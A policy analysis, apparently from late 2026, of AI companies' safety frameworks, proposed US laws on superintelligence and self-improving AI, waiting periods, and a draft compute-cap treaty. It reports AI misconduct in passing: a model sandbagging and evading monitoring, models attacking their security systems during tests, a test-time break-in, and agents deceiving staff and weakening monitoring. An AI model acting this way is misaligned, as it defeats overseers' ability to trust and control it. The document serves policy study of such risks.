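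The most direct evidence came from trials on real products. Experts supervised the trials for safety but could not give Astra ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had broken into a version of a browser that lacked some of the usual protections. Twelve hours later, it had adapted the attack to the official release. It also took full control of a well-protected operating system within 12 hours, starting with an ordinary user's access.

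Irregular, however, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of its seven hardest challenges. One could argue that a browser and an operating system are not "many" critical systems. OpenAI chose the cautious interpretation and accepted the extra burden, but a company in a hurry could have decided the other way under the same wording.

The evidence for the safeguards is more mixed. In OpenAI's tests with prompts designed to get around refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI also adapted the hardest tasks from the test behind the Hugging Face incident to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its work. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to attack them in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI added automatic monitoring and at first limited the most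 advanced hacking features to a small group of testers.

But Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. It had more control over the reasoning it wrote down, and when testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught. According to the system card, observing no failures in testing does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings. This is especially true of a model that may recognise when it is being tested.

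The framework clearly affected OpenAI, which delayed work, restricted access and accepted monitoring that adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers. But the Hugging Face incident was partly responsible, since it led to the two-week pause before OpenAI had raised the alarm about Astra. OpenAI also never stopped all development of the model. It worked out the safeguards for a Critical model when it already had one, although in 2025 it had expected to update its framework before any model reached that level.

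### Thresholds that are hard to enforce

Independent reviewers have mostly criticised how much the companies leave to their own judgment. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* describes the current structure as more sensible than the previous one, but objects that the sections on safeguards generally do not specify how confident OpenAI must be that the safeguards work. It concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The newsletter review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the new lower capability levels but describes the governance section as thin and external accountability as limited.

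The thresholds are largely qualitative, and the three described here give no numbers. OpenAI's High threshold for biology requires that a model give a novice "meaningful" help compared with the tools of 2021. Anthropic's nearest equivalent refers to the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical training. Google DeepMind's refers to additional expected harm "at severe scale" compared with a world without generative AI.

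Suppose a model raises a novice's chance of making a weapon from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 2,000. If 1,000 people tried, the expected number of successes would rise from 0.1 to 0.5. One assessor could call this fivefold increase meaningful, while another could disagree because 1,999 of every 2,000 attempts would still fail. Both could be applying the word honestly, and an outside inspector would struggle to say which had broken the rule.

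Test scores make the decision look more exact than it is. Astra scored 63.33% on questions about practical laboratory knowledge, which is below OpenAI's warning level of 80%. But it had refused many of the questions, and counting every refusal as a correct answer raised the score to 90%. OpenAI treated the model as High based on the higher figure and other tests. For three newer tests of biological design, OpenAI said it was difficult to set a warning level and relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts.

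The companies also disagree about what to measure. One version of Anthropic's threshold for AI research is progress at twice the normal rate. If AI systems normally became nine times better in a year, by a combined measure of computing power and efficiency, they would have to become 81 times better in a year, which is two years of growth in one (9 × 9). One of OpenAI's indicators for its Critical level is a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Google DeepMind's first level requires only that progress is "substantially accelerating" because of AI. If progress doubled in speed, Anthropic's threshold could be met while OpenAI's indicator was still far off.

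Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in February that ruling out that a model had reached its AI research threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It revised the threshold's definition in April and again in July, when it described the threshold as difficult to put into practice.

Ambiguity in a safety framework matters more once a law requires the company to follow it. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety commitments, and possibly California's new AI safety law, when it released a new coding model. OpenAI denied the claim (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). OpenAI's framework can be read in more than one way. It requires safeguards against harmful actions by the model itself before large-scale internal use of any model rated High for cybersecurity. But the next column of the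 same table describes the danger as hacking ability "in conjunction with" the ability to act alone for long periods. A company could argue that the safeguards are required only when a model has both abilities.

There is a reasonable case for flexible wording. Anthropic found that fixed tests could miss new risks or indicate danger too early, and that detailed lists of future safeguards were too rigid. American officials had the same trouble with lists of dangerous pathogens. Still, flexible standards work best when someone other than the developer applies them. Anthropic requires an outside review of its risk report only when the report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version omits important information. Its oversight trust can also request a review at any time.

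### Testing after the model exists

A capability gate can come too late, because a developer can only test a model that already exists. By the time a test shows that a model is dangerous, thieves can steal its parameters, employees can misuse it, and it may already have acted on its own. In the Hugging Face incident, the harm happened during the capability test, so a gate on release would not have prevented it.

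Defenders of capability gates reply that developers can forecast what a model will be able to do and test it during training, so they don't have to wait until it is finished. OpenAI's framework allows for this when forecasts suggest a severe risk before release. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" below its critical levels, so that it has time to prepare before a model reaches those levels.

Gating by capability depends on a safety margin between the warning level and the dangerous level. Suppose a developer tests its models each time effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) grows fourfold, and the warning level is set at one-sixth of the effective compute of the dangerous level. A model that just misses the warning level will have at most four times as much effective compute at the next test, so it will still be below the dangerous level. If the margin were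 only threefold, the model could pass the dangerous level between tests.

Anthropic's first policy used a sixfold margin. The company removed the margin in October 2024 because the science of testing was not mature enough to predict how large it should be. The company also admitted that in one area it had not designed its tests to establish the margin.

Astra's results show why prediction is difficult. In one test of protein design, Astra scored 0.40, up from Sol's 0.30. The warning level is 0.60, so two more gains of that size would reach it. In a test involving the outer shells of viruses, Astra's score did not improve. But on Sandbox Bench, the number of successful attacks rose from one to ten in one generation. A forecaster who extended the trend from earlier models could easily have missed that increase.

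Testing during development caught Astra's hacking ability before the public could use the model, but only after the ability existed inside OpenAI. Early testing therefore addresses the timing objection fairly well when the main danger comes from customers, but less well when it comes from theft or from the model's own actions during training. In those cases a developer needs strong containment before it knows whether the model requires it, much as a laboratory uses a higher biosafety level for an unfamiliar virus.

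### Defining superintelligence in law

The Sanders–Casar bill would use a capability threshold to define what is legally prohibited. It includes penalties, so developers would need to know in advance which systems it covers.

Superintelligence is difficult to define in law. In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom described it as an intellect that greatly outperforms people in virtually all domains of interest. That is precise enough for a philosophical discussion, but a court would also have to know what margin counts as "greatly", which domains count, and whether to compare the system with an average person, the best expert or a large organisation.

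Current models have uneven abilities, even within a single area such as laboratory troubleshooting, which makes these questions harder. Astra scored 55.78% on questions about problems in virology experiments, where a virologist at about the 80th percentile scores 31%. It scored 41.36% on questions about errors in published laboratory procedures, where the comparable expert score was 54%. A developer could keep finding tests on which a system scores below experts long after the system had become extremely dangerous.

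The capability also depends on the resources a model is given, not just its parameters. OpenAI's browser trial gave Astra web access, research tools, up to 64 helper agents and many hours to work. With less time or fewer tools, it might have failed. A legal definition would have to specify such conditions, or a developer could keep a system outside the definition by testing it without enough time or tools.

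The main legal objection to a ban defined by outcome is that it may be too vague. In the United States, constitutional due process requires criminal laws to give people fair notice of what is forbidden and give officials enough guidance to prevent arbitrary enforcement. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law that covered crimes with a "serious potential risk" of physical injury, because judges had to imagine the ordinary version of a crime and then estimate how risky it was. A developer could make a similar objection, because when it starts training a model, it can't know exactly what the model will be able to do and so can't be sure whether it is about to break the law.

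In the same judgment, the Court did not doubt that laws could apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to what somebody had actually done. A court dealing with a finished AI system could likewise examine the system itself instead of an imaginary one. In *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Court accepted more vagueness in business regulation than in criminal law, partly because companies can ask regulators to clarify a rule. It added that a vague law is less unfair if it applies only to people who know what they are doing.

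Congress could therefore probably draft a ban that survives this objection. It could direct an agency to turn the definition into published tests, let developers ask for a ruling before training, and punish only those who violate the ban knowingly or recklessly. The ban would then work much like a company's safety framework, except that a public official would decide.

Timing would be harder to fix, because a ban that applied only to a finished superintelligence would take effect too late, as would a ban on finished mirror cells. To prevent one from being built, the law would also have to cover attempts, and officials would have to forecast what a training run was likely to produce. Otherwise they would need a limit they could check beforehand, such as a cap on training compute or a waiting period for AI-built AI.

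### Approval and evaluation in three other proposals

Other members of Congress have proposed regulating dangerous models without banning superintelligence as such. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* compared three major proposals in December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, and none had become law by 4 December.

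| Proposal | Main features | Main limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Government evaluation and the power to block a dangerous model | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Government approval before the release of an advanced model | The approval requirement applies at release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside AI companies, limits on how fast capabilities grow, liability for harm to third parties from a model's unintended actions | Most measures would take 18 months to start |

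All three would address the complaint that companies judge their own models. They would not make the thresholds clearer, since government evaluators would also have to decide when a model is dangerous. The MONITOR Act has the simplest gate, because a developer would need permission before release and could not rely on its own reading of the test results. But requiring approval before release would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face.

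The SAFE AI Act looks better suited to dangers that arise during development, because evaluators inside a company could see a model before it was finished. The delay is a serious weakness in such a fast-moving field. Anthropic rewrote its own policy in February 2026 and then amended it four times in less than five months.

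## Recursive self-improvement: limits on using AI to build AI

Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI models to build more capable AI models, which then do the same. In its full form, no human takes part. All three company frameworks have a threshold for AI research, because a model that speeds up this research affects every later model. Two proposals from the autumn of 2026 would restrict the practice directly. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, wants to ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants a legal waiting period before a new frontier model may help improve later ones.

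### The feedback loop

A company trains a model, and its staff use the model to write code, prepare training data and plan experiments, so the next model is ready sooner. If that model is also better at research, the one after it is ready even sooner.

Whether recursive self-improvement keeps getting faster depends on how much each model speeds up research and how much harder the next improvement is to find. Suppose the first new generation takes 12 months and each generation makes research 1.5 times as fast. If improvements get no harder to find, the next generations take 8 months, 5.3 months and 3.6 months, and any number of generations would fit into 36 months. Real development times can't shrink that far, because training runs take time and companies have a limited number of chips. If each generation instead needs 1.5 times as much research as the last, the two effects cancel and every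 generation takes 12 months.

AI companies have used AI in their own work for years. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, the forecaster Lifland (2026) quotes Amodei describing a broad spectrum of such uses. Routine uses, such as writing code to filter data, are at one end. At the other end, a model would build its successor, which would build its own successor, without any human intervention or understanding. Amodei calls this "full RSI" and writes that AI can't do it yet but may be able to soon.

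Most current practice lies between the two, with people choosing the goals and checking the results. Their working hours limit how fast the loop can run, and they have a chance to notice when something goes wrong. A model that built its successor alone would remove both the limit on speed and the chance for people to notice problems.

### How far the loop has gone

The best evidence comes from METR, a Californian nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its researchers worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that they interviewed staff and studied data on training, computing power and unreleased models. METR takes donations and does not accept payment from AI companies, though the companies give it free use of their models.

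METR mainly compared how fast Anthropic's models improved before and after October 2025, using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since that date, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, and that the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

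METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It estimated, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI use accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If that estimate is right, Anthropic would have been improving its models at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI help.

The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate the real improvement. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster. But METR thought the figure could be too low if AI takes over more research tasks.

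METR's evidence is also hard for others to check, because Anthropic removed most of what METR considered its most useful evidence from the published report. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that these details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. That is a fair reason for secrecy, but it makes outside access more important. METR compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that the public one understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

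Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI mostly assists them and rarely makes fully autonomous contributions, though METR saw signs that this would soon change. In informal polls, staff said the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and an individual's speedup is not the same as the whole company's.

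Another measure is the amount of code. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, concluded that this implies each researcher's output had more than doubled, if the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree. In a simple model where coding and other work matter equally and only coding increases, eight times as much code raises output by the square root of eight, or about 2.8 times. If half of the new code is padding, output only doubles. Even if each researcher's output doubled, the company would not progress twice as fast if experiments had to wait for chips.

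The estimates have been rising. The blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic had recently estimated the speedup in its own documents at 1.5 or more, and then at about 1.7. METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded from the report that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy. METR's interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so the index alone can't establish whether progress has reached the twofold rate set by the threshold. McCandlish promised a company report on the question.

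METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in that conclusion. So by late 2026, AI was substantially speeding up AI research in at least one leading company, with people still in charge. Thezvi thinks a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away. That is possible, but it assumes that better AI assistance will lead to autonomous research without a long delay.

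### Khanna's ban on self-improving AI

Khanna announced the Human Control Over AI Act on 28 September 2026 and gave CNBC a summary before introducing the bill. According to *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026), the bill would ban recursively self-improving models and any model that by itself rewrites its basic goals or the controls people use to contain it and shut it down. The ban would end only once federal safeguards were in place and a new agency had approved the activity. The bill would therefore impose a moratorium followed by special approval and would not permanently prohibit any class of work.

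The agency would also license the training and deployment of frontier models, and auditors inside each company would report to it. Employees who disabled safeguards or knowingly deployed an unauthorised system would face criminal penalties. Companies would need extensive liability insurance before releasing a model.

The main difficulty is defining self-improving AI. Khanna has described it as AI that people no longer train and that can train itself, according to IANS's *Congressman Ro Khanna seeks US-China AI treaty*. He said nobody could build it yet and that governments should act before anybody can. Under that definition, the ban would not restrict any of the work METR studied. Like a ban on mirror organisms, it would sacrifice little today but have the weakness of allowing every step before the last.

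A broader reading of "recursively self-improve" would cover a company whose staff use one model to help build the next. That would halt much of the current work at the leading companies. Because the bill carries criminal penalties, it would have to specify which reading applies and how much human involvement is enough. Otherwise, a company could have one employee approve each training run without understanding it, and claim that a person was in charge.

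The bill's prospects improved in November but are still poor. In September, House Speaker Mike Johnson said he hoped any safeguards would be voluntary, according to Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI*. Democrats then won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). That is short of the 60 Senate votes most bills need, and well short of the two-thirds of each chamber needed to override a veto. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes President Trump as hostile to anything that could hinder the industry. Khanna also supports the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which is in committee in both chambers, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence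 ban*.

### Amodei's waiting period

In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. He also worried about the break-in at Hugging Face. He proposed placing evaluators inside every frontier company, an agreement among democratic countries to limit the pace of progress, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian countries.

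*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) sets out five principles for American legislation. One is a "speed limit" to prevent full recursive self-improvement. It would bar using a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities to enhance the capabilities of future frontier models for a set time, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. A qualified agency could extend this period substantially.

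These limits are meant to give people time to examine a model before it influences its successors, and they have good reason to want that time. According to the *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI reported that month that its agents had tried to deceive staff and weaken the company's monitoring systems while doing internal coding tasks.

Khanna's ban depends on how autonomously a model works. Amodei's waiting period applies regardless of autonomy, even to a new model that only assists people, so it would affect what companies do now. The waiting period also ends automatically unless the agency extends it, whereas the ban continues until officials act.

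Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for each of its new frontier models. Like the proposed law, it restricts only work that improves the capabilities of later models, so staff can still use a new model for safety and security. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Amodei may lengthen the period over time. Two weeks is short for a serious investigation. OpenAI took more than three weeks to decide that Astra had reached its Critical threshold, and METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic.

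Anthropic separately postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict very large amounts of data. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that it had freed staff who found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues. He said he would extend it if safety work was not far enough along by January. The delay applies to one training run, unlike the 14-day rule, which applies to each new frontier model.

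Anthropic has a large financial stake in which rules Congress chooses. Eleven days before the essay, it completed the largest initial public offering on record, raising $81 billion, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. In its stock-market filing, the company warned that some proposed American laws could nationalise frontier AI systems or force their shutdown. A wait of two or three months would be far easier for the company to tolerate. This doesn't make the proposal wrong, but it is a reason to ask for independent estimates of how much it would achieve.

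### What a fixed wait limits

Suppose a company can build a successor within 30 days of being allowed to use its newest model for the work. That is fast but not absurd, since Anthropic finished training three internal models between July and October 2026. The table compares a company that can use each new model this way immediately with one that must wait 60 days.

| Day | No wait | 60-day wait |
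| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Model A is ready and starts helping | Model A is ready |
| 30 | Model B is ready and starts helping | Model A is still waiting |
| 60 | Model C is ready and starts helping | Model A starts helping |
| 90 | Model D is ready and starts helping | Model B is ready |
| 180 | Seventh model (G) is ready | Model C is ready |
| 360 | Thirteenth model (M) is ready | Model E is ready |

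The first company completes 12 generations after Model A in about a year, and the second completes four. In general, if development takes *d* days and the wait lasts *w* days:

*generations per year* = 365 / (*d* + *w*)

| Development time | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90 days | 4.1 | 3.5 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| 30 days | 12.2 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| 10 days | 36.5 | 15.2 | 5.2 | 3.7 |
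| Almost none | No limit | 26.1 | 6.1 | 4.1 |

The last row shows why the idea is attractive. AI may keep shortening development time, but it can't shorten the wait. The rule would have little effect on a slow company but a large effect on one whose self-improvement loop was running out of control.

But the wait does not limit how much better each generation is than the last. While the newest model waits, staff and older models can keep collecting ideas, and the company can buy more chips. Twelve steps that each make a model 1.5 times as capable, on some suitable measure, multiply its capability by about 130, and four steps of 3.4 times multiply it by slightly more. The rule may even encourage larger steps, since each new model brings another wait, and larger steps make it easier for a model to pass a warning level between tests.

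A company could also avoid the proposed wait by improving its models in small steps. The wait applies to a model with "significantly greater" capabilities. If that meant at least 20% better than the previous model, four improvements of 19% would double a model's capability without triggering a wait. Lawmakers could prevent this by requiring each model to be compared with the last one that had completed its wait. They would also have to define when the wait begins, or a company could declare a model finished early and keep training it.

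Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a research group that has modelled the law's effects. The group assumed that the law began in January 2027 and covered every incremental improvement, which Lifland calls generous.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
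| Wait of 14 days, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

These are medians of very wide distributions. They correspond to roughly one waiting period before the first milestone and two before the second, which suggests that the model has few generations between current AI and full automation. If so, no short wait can add much delay. In the same model, the six-week postponement of pretraining causes a delay of only two or three days because other research continues, though Lifland thinks that figure is slightly too low.

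In September Amodei wrote that an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used the time for safety research. A wait of 60 to 90 days would provide only a fraction of that time. With only two waits before the second milestone, each would have to last about six months to gain a year. The agency's power to extend the waits may therefore matter more than their initial length.

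### Objections and replies

The AI Futures Project supports waiting periods but considers them far too weak. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than America's lead over China, so doing it requires an international agreement. The group wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiate. Under its plan, if talks failed and China raced ahead, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. Amodei replies that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and companies can build it safely.

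His first reason applies mainly to a pause by one side. thezvi wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included everyone, and complains that he gives no reason for his claim that AI can be built safely. The criticism is fair, because the case for a wait of two or three months depends heavily on how close researchers are to making AI safe. But a waiting period does not rule out a later agreement, and it would give companies and inspectors practice with a rule that such an agreement might need.

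The opposite complaint is that strict rules protect companies that are already ahead. When Amodei called for mandatory testing in June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) expected critics to accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. This complaint seems mostly wrong for a waiting period, which slows the fastest developer most. A 60-day wait between generations cuts the number a company can produce each year by two-thirds if each takes 30 days to develop, but by only 40% if each takes 90. The complaint is stronger against Khanna's bill, because a newcomer would find licences and extensive insurance harder to afford than Anthropic would.

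Critics also fear that a regulator with too much discretion could extend the wait without limit, turning it into a ban. In its June framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic supported letting the government block dangerous models but warned against heavy-handed powers. In October the company circulated a draft bill that would let officials ask a court to block a model only if it was about to cause a disaster, according to Lau and colleagues. The bill set the threshold at $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt. Safety advocates called it too weak, and Anthropic agreed to reconsider the thresholds.

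Amodei's November essay asks for broader powers to block models, with a defined procedure to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland doubts that anyone can avoid contested judgments while the science of risk assessment is so immature, but prefers such judgments to leaving the decision to companies. Congress could set a maximum length for the waiting period and require published reasons for each extension.

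Others point to China, whose developers would not have to wait. Khanna's answer is a verifiable treaty. He argues that Beijing does not want to lose control of AI either and that a closed society has more to fear from it. Trump and Xi Jinping had just agreed to begin talks on AI risks. Amodei would combine such talks with export controls on chips. If the AI Futures Project is right, a wait of 60 to 90 days would use up two to five months of the American lead, a serious loss if that lead is short. It would also be hard to check that a foreign company was following the rule, since its staff could use a new model internally without anyone outside noticing.

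### Coding help, customers and safety research

Any rule about using AI to build AI has to separate that work from a company's other work. Fixing a bug in the billing software is clearly allowed, but fixing one in the program that feeds data into a training run could bring the next model forward by a week. Exempting ordinary coding would defeat the purpose, because coding is one of the main ways AI now speeds up research. Judging each request by its purpose would be unworkable when a model handles a huge number of them. Denying a waiting model access to the code, data and computers used to develop frontier models would be more practical. This would also stop some harmless work, but an embedded evaluator could check compliance using the access records.

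Such a rule would also have to cover teaching. A new model can write exercises for its successor or score the successor's answers without working on the company's code, and this may pass on its abilities directly.

A law that made only the developer wait would leave another gap. If the developer released the model during the wait, a competitor could buy access and use it to improve its own models before the developer was allowed to do the same. This would put the company that built the better model at a disadvantage. To avoid this, the wait would have to apply to every frontier developer that uses the model.

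Safety research is the hardest case. Finding security flaws with a new model is a good reason for an exemption, and keeping the best tools from safety researchers for three months could do harm. But a method for catching errors in a model's reasoning might make the model more honest and also help train a much stronger one. Researchers may not know which use will matter more, and a company that wanted to avoid the wait could describe much of its work as safety research. The stem cell guidelines have a similar weakness where they depend on what scientists intend.

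One solution would be to restrict the use of results instead of the research. Safety staff could use the new model from the first day, but the company could not use their findings in a more capable model until the wait ended. An outside evaluator could allow a finding to be used early if it fixed an urgent danger. The restriction would delay some safety improvements, and the evaluator would need enough access and expertise to recognise a capability gain that the company had labelled as safety work.

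## A draft treaty on superintelligence: compute caps and banned research

In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, published a draft treaty that would stop AI developers rather than just slow them down, as a waiting period does. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would cap training compute, put most AI chips under inspection and prohibit some kinds of AI research.

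The draft treaty defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No court could safely test a system for that ability, so the draft treats any unauthorised training above its compute caps as an attempt to build one. This avoids the problem of definition that the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act faces, but it also forbids many models that nobody would call superintelligent.

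The halt has no end date and might last decades. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting it once researchers have succeeded for years at alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), experts agree that the researchers' methods would work on superintelligence, and governments can control misuse. The details of these conditions still have to be worked out.

### Training limits and chip clusters

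Article IV sets three limits on training compute. The middle one, 10^23 FLOP, applies to post-training, which here means any further training of a model that existed before the treaty.

| Training compute | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Report in advance, written approval from American and Chinese inspectors, approved techniques only |
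| More than 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| More than 10^23 FLOP of post-training | Prohibited |

In the monitored tier, a developer must hand over its training code and give inspectors supervised access to its data. Inspectors work at the training site, and the treaty's technical body can pause a run if the model shows worrying abilities. The body's director-general can exempt safe activities, such as medical technology or self-driving cars, unless the United States or China objects. These exemptions can extend to the top tier, above 10^24 FLOP, which is off limits by default.

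The cap is low compared with recent training runs. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and by mid-2025 developers had already trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but they think nobody can confidently predict this before training.

Inspectors can enforce a compute limit only if they know where the chips are. The draft measures clusters in units of Nvidia's H100 AI chip. Anyone with a cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a declared and monitored facility. The table shows how long each size of cluster would take to reach the limits, and how easily Scher and colleagues think governments could find it.

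| Cluster size in H100s | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Finding it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | 2 minutes | 3 hours | Easy |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Probably easy |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 28 hours | 4 months | Hard |
| 16 | 1 week | 2 years | Very hard |

The owner of the largest undeclared cluster could thus break the reporting rule in a week but would need two years to exceed the cap.

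### Controlled and prohibited research

Article VIII restricts research that would "materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence) or make the treaty harder to verify. It names four subjects:

- better methods for training general-purpose AI, if they would significantly increase its capabilities or greatly reduce the compute it needs;
- methods for spreading a training run over many sites outside monitored facilities, or for evading the compute limits;
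- advances in manufacturing AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate models, stays legal as long as it does not advance general abilities.

A division of the technical body sorts all restricted research into two tiers, controlled and prohibited. Governments must monitor controlled research and make it available to the division for review. They must prevent prohibited research, and may not fund, host, teach or publish it. The draft does not assign the four restricted subjects to tiers, so a scientist could not tell from it whether work on a new training method would be monitored or prohibited.

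Every member country has a representative in the division, which can redraw both the outer boundary of restricted research and the line between the two tiers. In an emergency the director-general can move either line at once, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. The council starts with two members, the United States and China, and each has a veto, so either can keep an outdated prohibition in force or block a new one that the other thinks urgent.

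### Why a cap on compute is not enough

A developer can improve a model by using more compute or by using the same compute more efficiently. Scher and colleagues think a treaty that limited only the amount of compute would fail, for three reasons.

The most predictable is steady progress in algorithms, the procedures by which a computer trains and runs a model. They take the compute needed for a given capability to fall threefold each year. A capability that takes 10^25 FLOP today would then take this much after five years:

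10^25 / 3^5 = 10^25 / 243 ≈ 4 × 10^22 FLOP

That is about 25 times below the cap. A cluster of 16 H100s could do it in a month, and nobody would have to declare the cluster. The training run would still be illegal without approval, but no inspector would see it. If the trend continued long enough, ordinary consumer computers would become dangerous. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those, and think it would be wrong to try.

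Progress can also come in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. A steady decline in the compute needed would at least warn officials that the cap was becoming less effective, but a jump might not.

The third possibility is an approach to AI quite different from today's that needs far less compute. A compute cap would do little to limit it, so the draft also lets the division restrict research outside current machine learning if that research seems likely to lead to superintelligence.

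### The threefold estimate in 2026

More recent estimates of the yearly fall vary a lot. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study that estimates a factor of two to six. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites a factor of about six. Barnett (2026), who helped write the draft treaty, gives a range of 3 to 60 in *The Closing Window*. The table applies these rates to a model that takes 10^25 FLOP today.

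| Yearly fall | Compute needed after five years | Time on 16 H100s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 times | 3 × 10^23 FLOP | 7.5 months |
| 3 times | 4 × 10^22 FLOP | 1 month |
| 6 times | 1.3 × 10^21 FLOP | 1 day |
| 60 times | 1.3 × 10^16 FLOP | 1 second |

Extending the highest estimate for five years, as the last row does, gives an absurd forecast. But even the difference between threefold and sixfold a year is large. A model that took 10^25 FLOP to train when MIRI published the draft could be trained under the cap after about two years at the threefold rate, and after only 15 or 16 months at the sixfold rate.

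A result from September 2026 suggests that the cap has already lost much of its margin. In *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), Magic, a company without a giant cluster, reported matching the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading model that anyone can download, with about one-fiftieth of the compute. Magic's run used about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly half of what OpenAI used to pretrain GPT-3 in 2020, and cost about $500,000. The cap alone would have allowed this run, but the list of approved techniques would have stopped it unless inspectors had already accepted Magic's methods. This is good evidence that a treaty has to cover research as well as compute, though one company's gain over one model doesn't establish a yearly rate of improvement.

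However, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023 may have come from just two changes: the switch from an older design to the transformer, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both help more at large scale. If later progress is similar, someone with a small hidden cluster gains less from it than the average suggests, and a cap that keeps everyone at small scale would slow measured progress.

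*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) instead measured how much models improved when training compute stayed about the same. The fastest gain was 16 times the slowest, so any single rate hides a lot of variation. Threefold a year now looks like a low estimate for skilled teams with plenty of chips, but it may be about right or even too high for a covert team with 16 chips.

### Compute thresholds in current law

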